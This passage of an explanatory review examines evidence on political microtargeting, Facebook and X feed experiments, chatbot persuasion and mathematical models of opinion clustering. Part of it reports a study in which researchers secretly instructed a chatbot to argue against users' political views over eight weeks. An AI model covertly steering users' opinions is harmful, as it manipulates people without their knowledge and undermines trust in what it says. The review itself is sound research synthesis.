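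The turnout figures do not clearly conflict. Using participants' own reports, Allcott and colleagues could rule out changes of more than 0.69 percentage points. In official voting records, which Kim and colleagues also used, Allcott and colleagues found that seeing the advertisements was associated with 0.9 points lower turnout. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −3.1 to 1.3, which includes a loss of 1.86 points.

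But the disagreement could also come from the methods. Allcott and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, while the researchers who studied 2016 had to compare people whom advertisers had already chosen. If the 2016 comparisons are confounded, there may be no difference between the elections to explain. The evidence that ordinary campaign advertising had little effect in 2020 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hostile advertising changed votes in 2016. Settling the matter would require a randomised test of vote-suppressing advertisements, which no responsible researcher would run during a real election.

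### How much tailoring adds

None of these studies measured the gain from tailoring. When Allcott and colleagues removed list-targeted advertisements, they removed the messages as well as the targeting. To isolate tailoring, researchers have to keep the number of messages the same and change only who gets which one. They usually do this in survey experiments, where participants have to look at the message.

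Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used tests of many messages to predict which would work best on whom. According to Kim and colleagues, microtargeting produced 70% larger effects on issue attitudes. At that rate, if an untargeted message moves opinion by 2 percentage points, microtargeting adds another 1.4. The advantage depended on the issue. Messages for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, moved opinion whether the researchers had chosen them at random or for the recipient. On an immigration policy, only the microtargeted messages had a clear effect.

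Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a set of existing ones. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages tailored to people's demographic and political characteristics. Other participants received a message tailored to somebody with different characteristics, or the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about them. All three kinds of message were persuasive, but the correctly tailored ones had no clear advantage over the best untailored one.

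Another experiment from the same year, reported in Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched people's personalities. The researchers estimated that, among 100,000 people, correcting a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more, and going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

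The two results are compatible because the researchers used different baselines. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, as in the example where the party shows older voters the schools advertisement. A campaign without personality data would not send everyone the worst possible advertisement, so it would lose less than these figures suggest. Simchon and colleagues also asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, rather than measuring whether it changed their minds.

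Telling people that an advertisement is tailored to them may not help them resist it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies in which a pop-up warned some participants that an advertisement might be aimed at their personality. Even with the warning, advertisements that matched participants' personalities were more persuasive than those that didn't.

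A more basic reason to expect modest gains is that tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. In 2020 Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported on 59 experiments with political advertisements and found small effects that varied little with the message or the recipient. If the hospital advertisement adds about 3 points for nearly everyone and the schools advertisement adds about 2, knowing a voter's age does almost nothing to help a campaign choose between them.

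### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can tailor its arguments by answering each objection as the person raises it. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots were particularly effective with people who opposed the candidate, for example making Trump supporters more favourable to Kamala Harris. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

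The chatbots' advantage may not have come from personal data, because a conversation is also longer than an advertisement, contains more arguments and demands more attention. To measure the gain from tailoring, researchers would have to compare a chatbot that has information about the person with one that talks just as much but has none.

These experiments also don't measure how many people would receive a message outside the study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to receive it. If a conversation with a chatbot moves the opinions of those who have it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters have one, average opinion moves by 0.2 points.

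Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. They chose this issue because few people have firm opinions about it and because conversations about work or money give the chatbot a chance to bring it up.

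Other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Treatment | Effect on the opinion scale | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

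The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect just touches zero. Velez and colleagues call the effect significant because they tested only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. The effect on support for the $1,500 payment was not significant even on that test.

Most participants saw little of the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned a basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of that group never saw the subject mentioned. That share would probably be higher in an ordinary service, without payments for regular use or prompts to discuss the economy.

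Low exposure does not explain the whole difference. Among people who had a persuasive conversation because of the covert instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically devoted 54 words to a basic income in such a conversation, against 212 in the open one, so it had less opportunity to persuade.

Timing probably exaggerates the difference between the effects of the open and covert conversations. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many covert conversations had taken place weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of a covert conversation rose to 0.14 standard deviations. Participants in the open conversation also answered the same questions just before and just after a chatbot had plainly tried to change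 their answers, so some may have given the response they thought the researchers wanted.

Covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that gave the chatbot stronger instructions to persuade would risk losing more users.

In this experiment the chatbot argued against whatever each user already thought. If it had fully succeeded, supporters and opponents of a basic income would have moved towards each other. The 2020 campaigns, by contrast, mostly sent their advertisements to people who already agreed with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested both approaches, using personalised conversations in which a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken a person's stated view on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations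 reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. People who are already sure of a view may have little room to become surer, which would also help to explain why months of advertisements they already agree with change so little.

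## Testing whether personalised feeds change opinions

Platforms choose the posts in a personalised feed much as they choose advertisements, by predicting which items each user will respond to. Feeds might affect opinion more than advertisements because they take up far more of the screen. In autumn 2020, the average Facebook user in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues saw 23 political advertisements a week. In a parallel experiment, people with ordinary feeds saw an average of 267 posts a day. About 7% of what a typical American user saw was political, which suggests roughly 130 political posts a week.

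An experiment on feeds does not test the effects of advertising, or vice versa. Most posts on Facebook come from friends, Pages and groups that the user has chosen, while an advertiser can pay to reach people who have never heard of it. Removing political advertisements left the posts in the feed unchanged, while a new ranking simultaneously changes the amounts of news, entertainment and insults people see, and often how long they stay on the platform. If opinions shift after a new ranking, any of these changes could be the reason.

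The TikTok audit relied on test accounts, so the evidence on opinion has to come from experiments on real users.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large experiments were part of the same collaboration with Meta as the advertising study. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one, newest posts first, for some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Over three months, these people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts (15% more on Facebook) and more posts from untrustworthy sources (69% more on Facebook). On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change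 significantly.

A chronological feed still differs for each user. Someone whose friends are all conservative sees conservative friends' posts in either feed, only in a different order. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues therefore changed whose posts people saw. For three months from 24 September 2020, they moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups down the feeds of about half of 23,377 users. Like-minded sources accounted for 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side accounted for 27.9%, compared with 20.7% in the control group, and the rest of the difference came from sources that leaned neither way.

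The researchers found no significant effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation and extremity of opinion, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. The eighth was 0.056, in the opposite direction from what echo chamber theory predicts, as people who saw fewer like-minded posts judged candidates and voted slightly more in line with their ideology. This effect was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

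The change in political content was smaller than it looks from these percentages. The average person in the treatment group saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If about 7% of the 51 removed posts were political, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues included non-political posts on purpose, because a friend's hunting photographs can also be a sign of the friend's politics. But their result is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who lost most of their partisan news.

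Both experiments also took something away from people who already used Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues point out that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarisation by more than showing them less would reduce it. They avoided testing an increase for ethical reasons.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that adds posts from accounts they do not follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of the accounts they do. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for about seven weeks, and paid them to keep to it. 85% said they had done so always or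 most of the time.

Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand, and 580 of these had to switch to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed, and 1,841 of them had to switch to the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with similar people who did not. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

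| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of a person's priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

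All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. The issues in the first row were inflation, immigration and crime. The figure is the change in their average share of people's priorities, from 37.8% to 42.5%, so it doesn't mean that 4.7% of people adopted a Republican agenda.

The content of the feeds helps explain the direction of the change. In data collected through a browser extension that some participants installed, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both, but the algorithm barely increased their share. The algorithm also reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and gave more space to political activists and entertainment.

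#### Why turning it off did not reverse the effect

A small sample does not explain why only turning the algorithm on appeared to change opinions. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, turning it on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations to the right. If turning it off had an equal and opposite effect, the estimate would be about −0.12, but it was 0.02, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

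Gauthier and colleagues suggest that accounts people discover through the algorithm are part of the reason. Suppose Dana has always used the chronological feed. When she switches to the algorithm, it shows her posts by a conservative activist, and she follows him. Evan has used the algorithm for years and followed the same activist long ago. When he switches to the chronological feed, he still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone he follows. Turning the algorithm off therefore leaves much of what had influenced him in place.

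Among the 2,387 participants whose accounts the researchers could check, turning the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists, while turning it off made no significant difference. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts that people would have seen in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5), but it supports the idea that part of the algorithm's influence remains after someone turns it off.

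University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, presents the followed accounts as the explanation of the asymmetry. The paper is rightly more cautious, because opinions might also have lasted without further posts from the activists. People who use the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways unrelated to their feeds. They have to choose that feed actively, so they may care more about controlling what they see and react differently when they lose that control. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the results, but this cannot account for traits that nobody measured.

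A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would turn the algorithm on for people like Dana, then turn it off again for a random half of them. They could also ask a random half of the people whose algorithm was turned off to unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions returned to where they started only among people who unfollowed, the accounts would be the reason the effect lasts.

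#### Whether the parties moved apart

As in the bypass example, if everyone's opinions shift by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between groups doesn't change. X's algorithm could widen the gap between the parties only if it affected them differently.

When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, they found a shift among Republicans and independents but hardly any among Democrats, though they say the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. With 1,206 people in the relevant part of the experiment, the margin of error for a difference between two equal groups would be about 0.17 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect. Hardly any Democrats thought it unacceptable to investigate Trump, so that question had little chance of detecting a change among them. If the difference between the groups is real, the algorithm widened the gap between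 Democrats and everyone else. But the analysis combined Republicans with independents, and if independents moved towards Republicans, the gap between those two groups would have narrowed.

The researchers found no change in an index that combined partisanship and affective polarisation. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.035. People became more conservative on current issues without moving closer to the Republican Party or further from their opponents. According to the University of St. Gallen, political identities may take longer to change than opinions about the news.

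The algorithm slightly reduced the difference between the groups in how much of their political content was conservative. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The gap therefore fell from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points. However, when it came to posts by activists, the algorithm favoured those from each group's own side.

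Another study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, gives a possible reason why Democrats get more conservative posts. Democrats often reply to argue with posts that offend their values, and the algorithm may count each reply as a sign of interest. The researchers have not yet tested whether this causes the pattern. If it does, users can see more posts from the other side because they argue with them, and this exposure is unlikely to bring opinions closer together.

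### Changing how hostile the feed is

The tone of political posts may matter more for affective polarisation than which party they favour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking favoured posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Both left-leaning and right-leaning users reported feeling worse about their opponents after reading the posts it selected.

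Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, directly changed how much hostility people saw in their feeds. The 1,256 participants, Democrats and Republicans who used X, installed a browser extension that reordered their "For you" feeds. According to an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, opposition to compromise and support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

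After three days without changes, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, they added hostile posts from the user's own side, and participants saw 23% more.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals are wide (0.2 to 4.1 and −4.8 to −0.2), so the effects could be close to zero or nearly twice these estimates. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while reading hostile posts, but this effect did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

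This is better evidence of movement in opposite directions than the results from X's own algorithm. If a Democrat becomes colder towards Republicans and a Republican becomes colder towards Democrats, their feelings have moved apart, at least on the half of affective polarisation that concerns the other party. However, the researchers designed these feeds themselves. Their results show that a feed can change how people feel about the other party, but not how much X's usual ranking had already done so.

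#### The 2026 experiments

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankings or to the platforms' usual ones, and ran the experiment from September 2024 to February 2025. Two rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The third showed posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. The fourth favoured political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

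Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare the drop in the gap to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation. Allcott and colleagues cite a yearly rise of 0.021 standard deviations, which would make the overall fall equal to a little over one year's rise. The result is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests, because it just passes the usual threshold for significance and only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

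Two of the rankings had significant effects separately: the one that also reduced outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). Adding news seems to have changed people's feelings, although it did not measurably improve their knowledge of the news. The claim that targeting divides opinion assumes instead that people first come to know different things and then disagree.

These small effects need not conflict with the results from 2020. An effect of 0.027 is well within the general limit of 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues gave for all their outcomes. But they also report that their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019 on affective polarisation, so imprecision probably doesn't fully explain why they found no effect. What the researchers changed probably matters more. In the 2020 experiment, they reduced posts from like-minded people, and most of those posts had nothing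 to do with politics. Two of the 2024 rankings sorted posts by how constructive they were, and the others changed the political posts or the news.

Brady and colleagues ran their own ranking system on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that reduced the influence of politically extreme users. This third feed gave less weight to accounts that engagement ranking overamplifies, without removing controversial posts or balancing the parties' views (Kellogg Insight, *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*). People with this feed or the chronological one saw less contentious content and still enjoyed the platform.

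According to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), the Bluesky experiment mainly measured what users believed about others, such as how much of Bluesky was toxic and how strongly each party disliked the other. Users' own dislike of the other party and extreme opinions on six issues, including abortion and gun control, were exploratory outcomes. Someone can stop overestimating how much Republicans hate Democrats without changing their own view of abortion.

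### What a test for clustering needs

To test whether selecting posts by users' features separates opinions, researchers need a comparison feed that does not select by features. They could draw both feeds from one pool of political posts. Half the participants would get the posts that the system predicts they personally will respond to, and the other half would all get the same posts, chosen to suit the average user. Both groups would see equal numbers of political posts and equal amounts of hostility, so that researchers don't mistake an effect of hostility for an effect of personalisation. A chronological feed would not work as the comparison, because its content depends on whom each person follows.

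Researchers should then check that the feeds differ between groups in the way the theory predicts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to do this on X by comparing how common a type of post is in each account's algorithmic and chronological feeds, then averaging the results separately for each ideological group. If the algorithm separates users, it should increase posts that agree with them more than posts that do not. The 2023 experiment would count against this, since the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds rose by 72% (from 5.4% to 9.3%), compared with 3% for Republicans and independents.

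The main outcome should be the change in the gap between groups, not the average change in opinion:

change in gap = effect on Republicans − effect on Democrats

Here a positive effect means a move to the right. Measuring the difference in effect between two equal groups takes four times as many participants as measuring the average effect equally well, because the standard error of the difference is twice as large for the same number of people. Gauthier and colleagues could study the effect of turning the algorithm on for 1,206 people, but they would need about 4,800 to measure the difference as precisely.

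A wider gap is still not enough to show clustering, because opinions must also be alike within each group. One simple measure is the share of all variation in opinion that lies between groups:

C = B / (B + W)

In the formula C = B/(B + W), B is the variance of the group averages and W is the average variance within groups. Suppose two equal groups average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, so that B is 1. If W is 4, C is 0.2. If W then falls to 1 while the averages stay the same, C rises to 0.5, and the groups have become much more distinct without moving apart. If instead the averages move to 3.5 and 6.5 and W rises from 4 to 9, the gap between the groups grows by half but C stays at 0.2.

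Party averages would not reveal clusters that cut across the parties, such as a group for nuclear power and a group against it, each with members from both parties. To find such clusters, researchers would need to publish the full distribution of answers as well as the averages, and ask about enough issues to see whether the same people agree with each other on all of them.

The experiment should also include people who are new to the platform, since those who have used it for years may already follow the accounts that influence them. Surveys some months after the feeds return to normal would show whether any opinion clusters last.

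Finally, researchers would have to change the feeds of people who know each other. Like the advertising experiments, the feed experiments assigned individuals at random, so they can miss hostility that spreads from a participant to friends whose feeds didn't change. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure such effects, and that politicians and journalists might write differently if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

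One solution is to assign whole towns or networks of friends to the same feed, but this again takes more participants, because people in one town tend to resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of participants per town and r is the correlation between the opinions of people in the same town. With 200 participants per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the researchers would need three times as many people. They would also have to change the feeds on people's phones, which browser extensions cannot reach, so an experiment on this scale would probably need the platform's cooperation.

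## How separate exposure can turn into opinion clusters

An experiment on individuals might show that a message moves opinion by two points on a 100-point scale, but not what happens when everyone receives such messages for years and talks to other people in between. The shifts might add up until two groups are far apart, or conversation might cancel them out. Researchers mostly study this fourth link in the claim with mathematical models. They specify how one person's opinion changes from one round to the next, then calculate the result for a whole population.

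### A simple update rule

Put opinions about the bypass on a scale from −1 (completely against) to +1 (completely in favour). In each round, people keep most of their current opinion, move a little towards the population's average and move a little towards the message they receive:

next opinion = (1 − a − b) × current opinion + a × population average + b × message

Here a is the pull of other people and b is the pull of the messages. Suppose there are equal numbers of commuters and residents, all starting at 0. Commuters always receive a message at +1, and residents always receive one at −1. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the commuters' opinion is 0.10 after one round, 0.17 after two and 0.22 after three. The steps get smaller because the population average stays at 0 and pulls the commuters back harder as they move away from it. They stop at the opinion x where the two pulls are equal:

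b(1 − x) = ax, so x = b / (a + b)

The commuters therefore settle at 0.33 and the residents at −0.33. If the messages are ten times weaker (b = 0.01), the groups settle at only 0.05 and −0.05. If both groups see both messages equally often, the messages cancel out and both groups settle at 0, even if they start far apart.

When exposure is only partly separate, the gap between the groups equals the gap under complete separation multiplied by the dissimilarity index. If 80% of the messages commuters see favour the bypass, compared with 20% of those residents see, the index is 0.6. With the stronger messages, the groups settle at 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 and −0.20. The gap stays small if the messages hardly persuade anyone, even when exposure is completely separate, or if everyone sees the same messages, however persuasive they are.

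The rule assumes that everyone is influenced equally by the whole population. Suppose that 90% of the social influence on each person comes from their own group and 10% from the population as a whole. Only that 10% pulls the groups back together, so the commuters settle at b / (0.1a + b). With the weak messages, they settle at 0.01 / 0.03, or 0.33, the same as with messages ten times stronger in a population that mixes freely.

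Without messages, the rule is a version of the French–DeGroot model, in which people keep averaging their opinions with those of others. They normally end up agreeing as long as everyone is connected, directly or through other people. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people also remain attached to the opinion they started with, so disagreement can last.

The simple rule also makes the clusters too neat. Everyone in a group receives the same message and is influenced equally by it, so differences within the group disappear. C, the share of variation in opinion that lies between the groups, then reaches 1 even when the groups are only 0.1 apart. Real people also change their minds for unrelated reasons. If these add a random shift with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each person's opinion in every round, C is about 0.85 with the strong messages and 0.08 with the weak ones. With the weak messages,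 a chart of everyone's opinions would show one broad group rather than two clusters.

### Ignoring distant views

Under the simple rule, a message has its largest effect on the people who disagree with it most. In models with *bounded confidence*, people respond only to opinions close to their own. The best-known example is the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which each person adopts the average of their own opinion and all others within a certain distance of it.

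Suppose 11 people hold the opinions 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, and each listens to anyone at most 1.5 points away. The person at 0 hears only the person at 1 and moves to 0.5. The person at 5 hears the people at 4 and 6, whose opinions average 5, and doesn't move. People near the ends keep moving inwards until gaps of more than 1.5 points open between groups. After seven rounds, four people are at about 2, three at 5 and four at about 8, and they stay there. If people listen to anyone within 2.5 points, all 11 end up at 5.

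These clusters form without any advertisement, platform or difference in information. Once they have formed, a new message may have no effect. For example, an advertisement at 10 is two points from the nearest cluster, which is too far for anyone to listen to it.

A person in this model gives full weight to an opinion 1.5 points away but ignores one 1.6 points away. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, note that other researchers have questioned the psychology behind such a sharp cut-off. In their model, a message's influence falls smoothly the further it is from a person's opinion. The model also includes a network through which people influence one another, and a single sender who wants everyone's opinion to reach +1.

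The sender can move people less by sending everyone a more extreme message. With the sensitivity that Grünter and colleagues use in their example, the critical value is about 0.78. If everyone starts at 0 and the sender always recommends 0.7, they all reach 0.7. If the sender recommends 0.9 instead, they stop at about 0.05, because the message is too far from their opinions. The sender can bring everyone to +1 from any starting point by choosing a different message for each person and adjusting it as opinions change. Targeting therefore produces agreement in this model, because one sender is leading everyone to the same opinion.

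The result for the more extreme message depends on how the model treats people who reject it. In Grünter and colleagues' equation, a rejected message pulls a person towards 0, as if they had received a neutral one. It would be at least as natural to assume that people who reject a message keep their opinion. Under that assumption, a group that starts at 0 slowly moves all the way to 0.9, so the more extreme message no longer backfires.

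The evidence is mixed on whether people respond more to messages they already half agree with. *Going Viral*, a study of Nazi marches in Hamburg in 1932, used results from 622 voting precincts in six elections. The marches won the most votes in areas where support was already high, and drove some voters away. This pattern fits bounded confidence better than the simple rule. But the chatbots that argued for presidential candidates in 2024 had larger effects on people who opposed the candidate.

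### A feed that responds to opinions

So far the messages have stayed the same whatever people think. A platform's *recommender*, the algorithm that picks posts for a personalised feed, reacts to clicks, and clicks depend partly on opinions. The loop is closed when opinions shape clicks, clicks shape recommendations and recommendations shape opinions. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated such a loop for a feed like TikTok's. Each round has four steps:

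1. The recommender shows each user one video, which has a fixed stance between −1 and +1.
2. The user watches a share w of it. If x is the user's opinion and c is the video's stance, w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5xc)).
3. The user likes the video, dislikes it or does neither, depending mainly on how far its stance is from their opinion.
4. The user's opinion moves towards the video, and by more if they watched more of it: new opinion = 0.9 × [wc + (1 − w)x] + 0.1 × initial opinion.

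The recommender then gives each stance a score based on how often this user has liked it, how long the user has watched it and how popular it has recently been with all users. A setting called α determines how strongly the recommender favours high scores. A video whose score is 0.2 higher than another's is four times as likely to appear when α = 7 and 37 times as likely when α = 18.

Suppose Mia starts with an opinion of 0.2. She watches 55% of a video that matches her view exactly but 73% of one at +1, because the formula assumes that people watch videos on their own side for longer when the videos are more extreme. This favours recommending the extreme video, although she is less likely to "like" it. If she sees it, her opinion jumps to 0.73. The assumption about watch time produces some of the movement towards extremes in the simulations.

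#### How many stances are available

Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 rounds and repeated every setting 50 times. In one set of simulations, with α = 7, they changed only the number of stances, which were always evenly spaced:

| Stances available | What happened to opinions |
|---|---|
| 2 (only −1 and +1) | Moved strongly towards both ends |
| 3 to 9 | Moved closer together, especially when one stance was exactly neutral |
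| 11 or more | Changed little |

When videos can take only two stances, the recommender can show users only extreme videos. When a neutral stance is added, the neutral video usually goes viral. This makes sense because, in a model population that starts out mostly moderate, about 95% of users have at least a roughly even chance of liking a neutral video, compared with about 24% for a video at +1. The recommender counts likes from everyone, so it promotes the neutral video to everyone, and their opinions move towards it.

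These results help explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Models with only two extreme positions produced polarisation, while one that offered users content of any stance left the spread of opinion unchanged. The number of available stances could account for this difference, so a two-stance model is poor evidence that recommenders in general divide people.

In Davidson and Ye's simulations, a neutral video that could go viral reduced polarisation. Davidson and Ye compare the two-stance case to American politics and suggest that a system with more parties would be much less polarised. Their simulations don't test this, because the number of parties in a country doesn't determine how many moderate videos it has.

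#### Popular videos and personal taste

The weight that the recommender gives to general popularity also affects whether opinions diverge. With 11 stances, opinions spread further apart when this weight was below 0.5, particularly among people who started out moderate. Above 0.5, one video usually went viral and opinions came together. Davidson and Ye write that viral videos were nearly always neutral or close to it, and compare them to harmless memes. If hostile posts went viral instead, as Twitter's engagement ranking seemed to encourage, a weight above 0.5 could have a very different effect. Davidson and Ye also acknowledge that, except with two stances, their model allows only one video to go viral at a time, so two camps cannot each have their own viral video.

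When the recommender was more selective, moderate populations became more divided. With 21 stances and an α of about 16, the spread of opinion grew by 34%. But populations that were already divided became slightly less so. On this evidence, a recommender could help create a division without making an existing one worse, so a study of an already polarised country could miss the effect.

The measure of spread, however, does not show whether opinions have formed clusters. Davidson and Ye use twice the average distance from the mean, which equals 1 both when opinions are spread evenly from −1 to +1, with no clusters, and when they form two clusters, with half the population at −0.5 and half at +0.5.

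### Creators who follow their audience

Davidson and Ye keep the supply of videos fixed, but people who make videos often adapt to their viewers. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models this adaptation. A user's next opinion is a mixture of their initial opinion, their current opinion, the opinions of people they know and the opinion of a creator whose content the recommender shows them. A creator's next opinion is a similar mixture that includes the opinions of their current audience. Creators do not influence one another directly.

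The recommender can satisfy users by matching each with a creator who shares their opinion. Schüepp and colleagues show that when it optimises only for satisfaction, the creators form clusters. For example, a creator with an opinion of 0.1 whose viewers average 0.4 will drift towards 0.4 and then attract more viewers who hold that opinion. In their experiments, this kind of recommender also increased clustering among users. They prove that clustering is positively related to how much recommended content influences users, much as a larger b moves the groups further apart under the simple rule.

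They then designed a recommender that also considers the people who can influence a user through a chain of up to d social connections. With a large d, there are fewer clusters of creators than with a small d, but satisfaction is lower.

Together, the two studies suggest how the range of content on a platform could narrow. If moderate creators follow their audiences in two directions, a platform that started with 11 stances may end up with only a few, and Davidson and Ye found the largest effects when there were few stances. Nobody has shown that this happens on a real platform, and the clusters need not be at the extremes.

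Unlike Davidson and Ye, Schüepp and colleagues measure clustering directly. They sort users into clusters by opinion and calculate a *silhouette* for each user:

s = (distance to the nearest other cluster − distance within own cluster) / the larger of the two

If Mia's average distance is 0.1 from the others in her cluster and 0.5 from those in the nearest other cluster, her silhouette is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8. A value near 1 means that she clearly belongs to her cluster. But sorting people into groups produces fairly high values even when there are no real clusters. If opinions are spread evenly along a line and a researcher cuts the line in half, the average silhouette is about 0.63. The silhouette also does not depend on scale, so distances of 0.01 and 0.05 would give Mia the same 0.8. It is therefore more useful for comparing recommenders, as Schüepp and colleagues do, than for deciding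 whether one population is divided.

### Candidates who move apart

Political division can also grow when candidates change their policies, even if voters' opinions stay the same. Prummer (2020), in *Micro-targeting and polarization*, models an election in which candidates choose their policies and advertise in chosen media outlets, whose audiences differ in size and ideology. Prummer's measure of *media centrality*, which combines differences in ideology with the structure of the media network, determines where a candidate should advertise and which policy to offer. In general, more fragmented media lead to more polarised policies.

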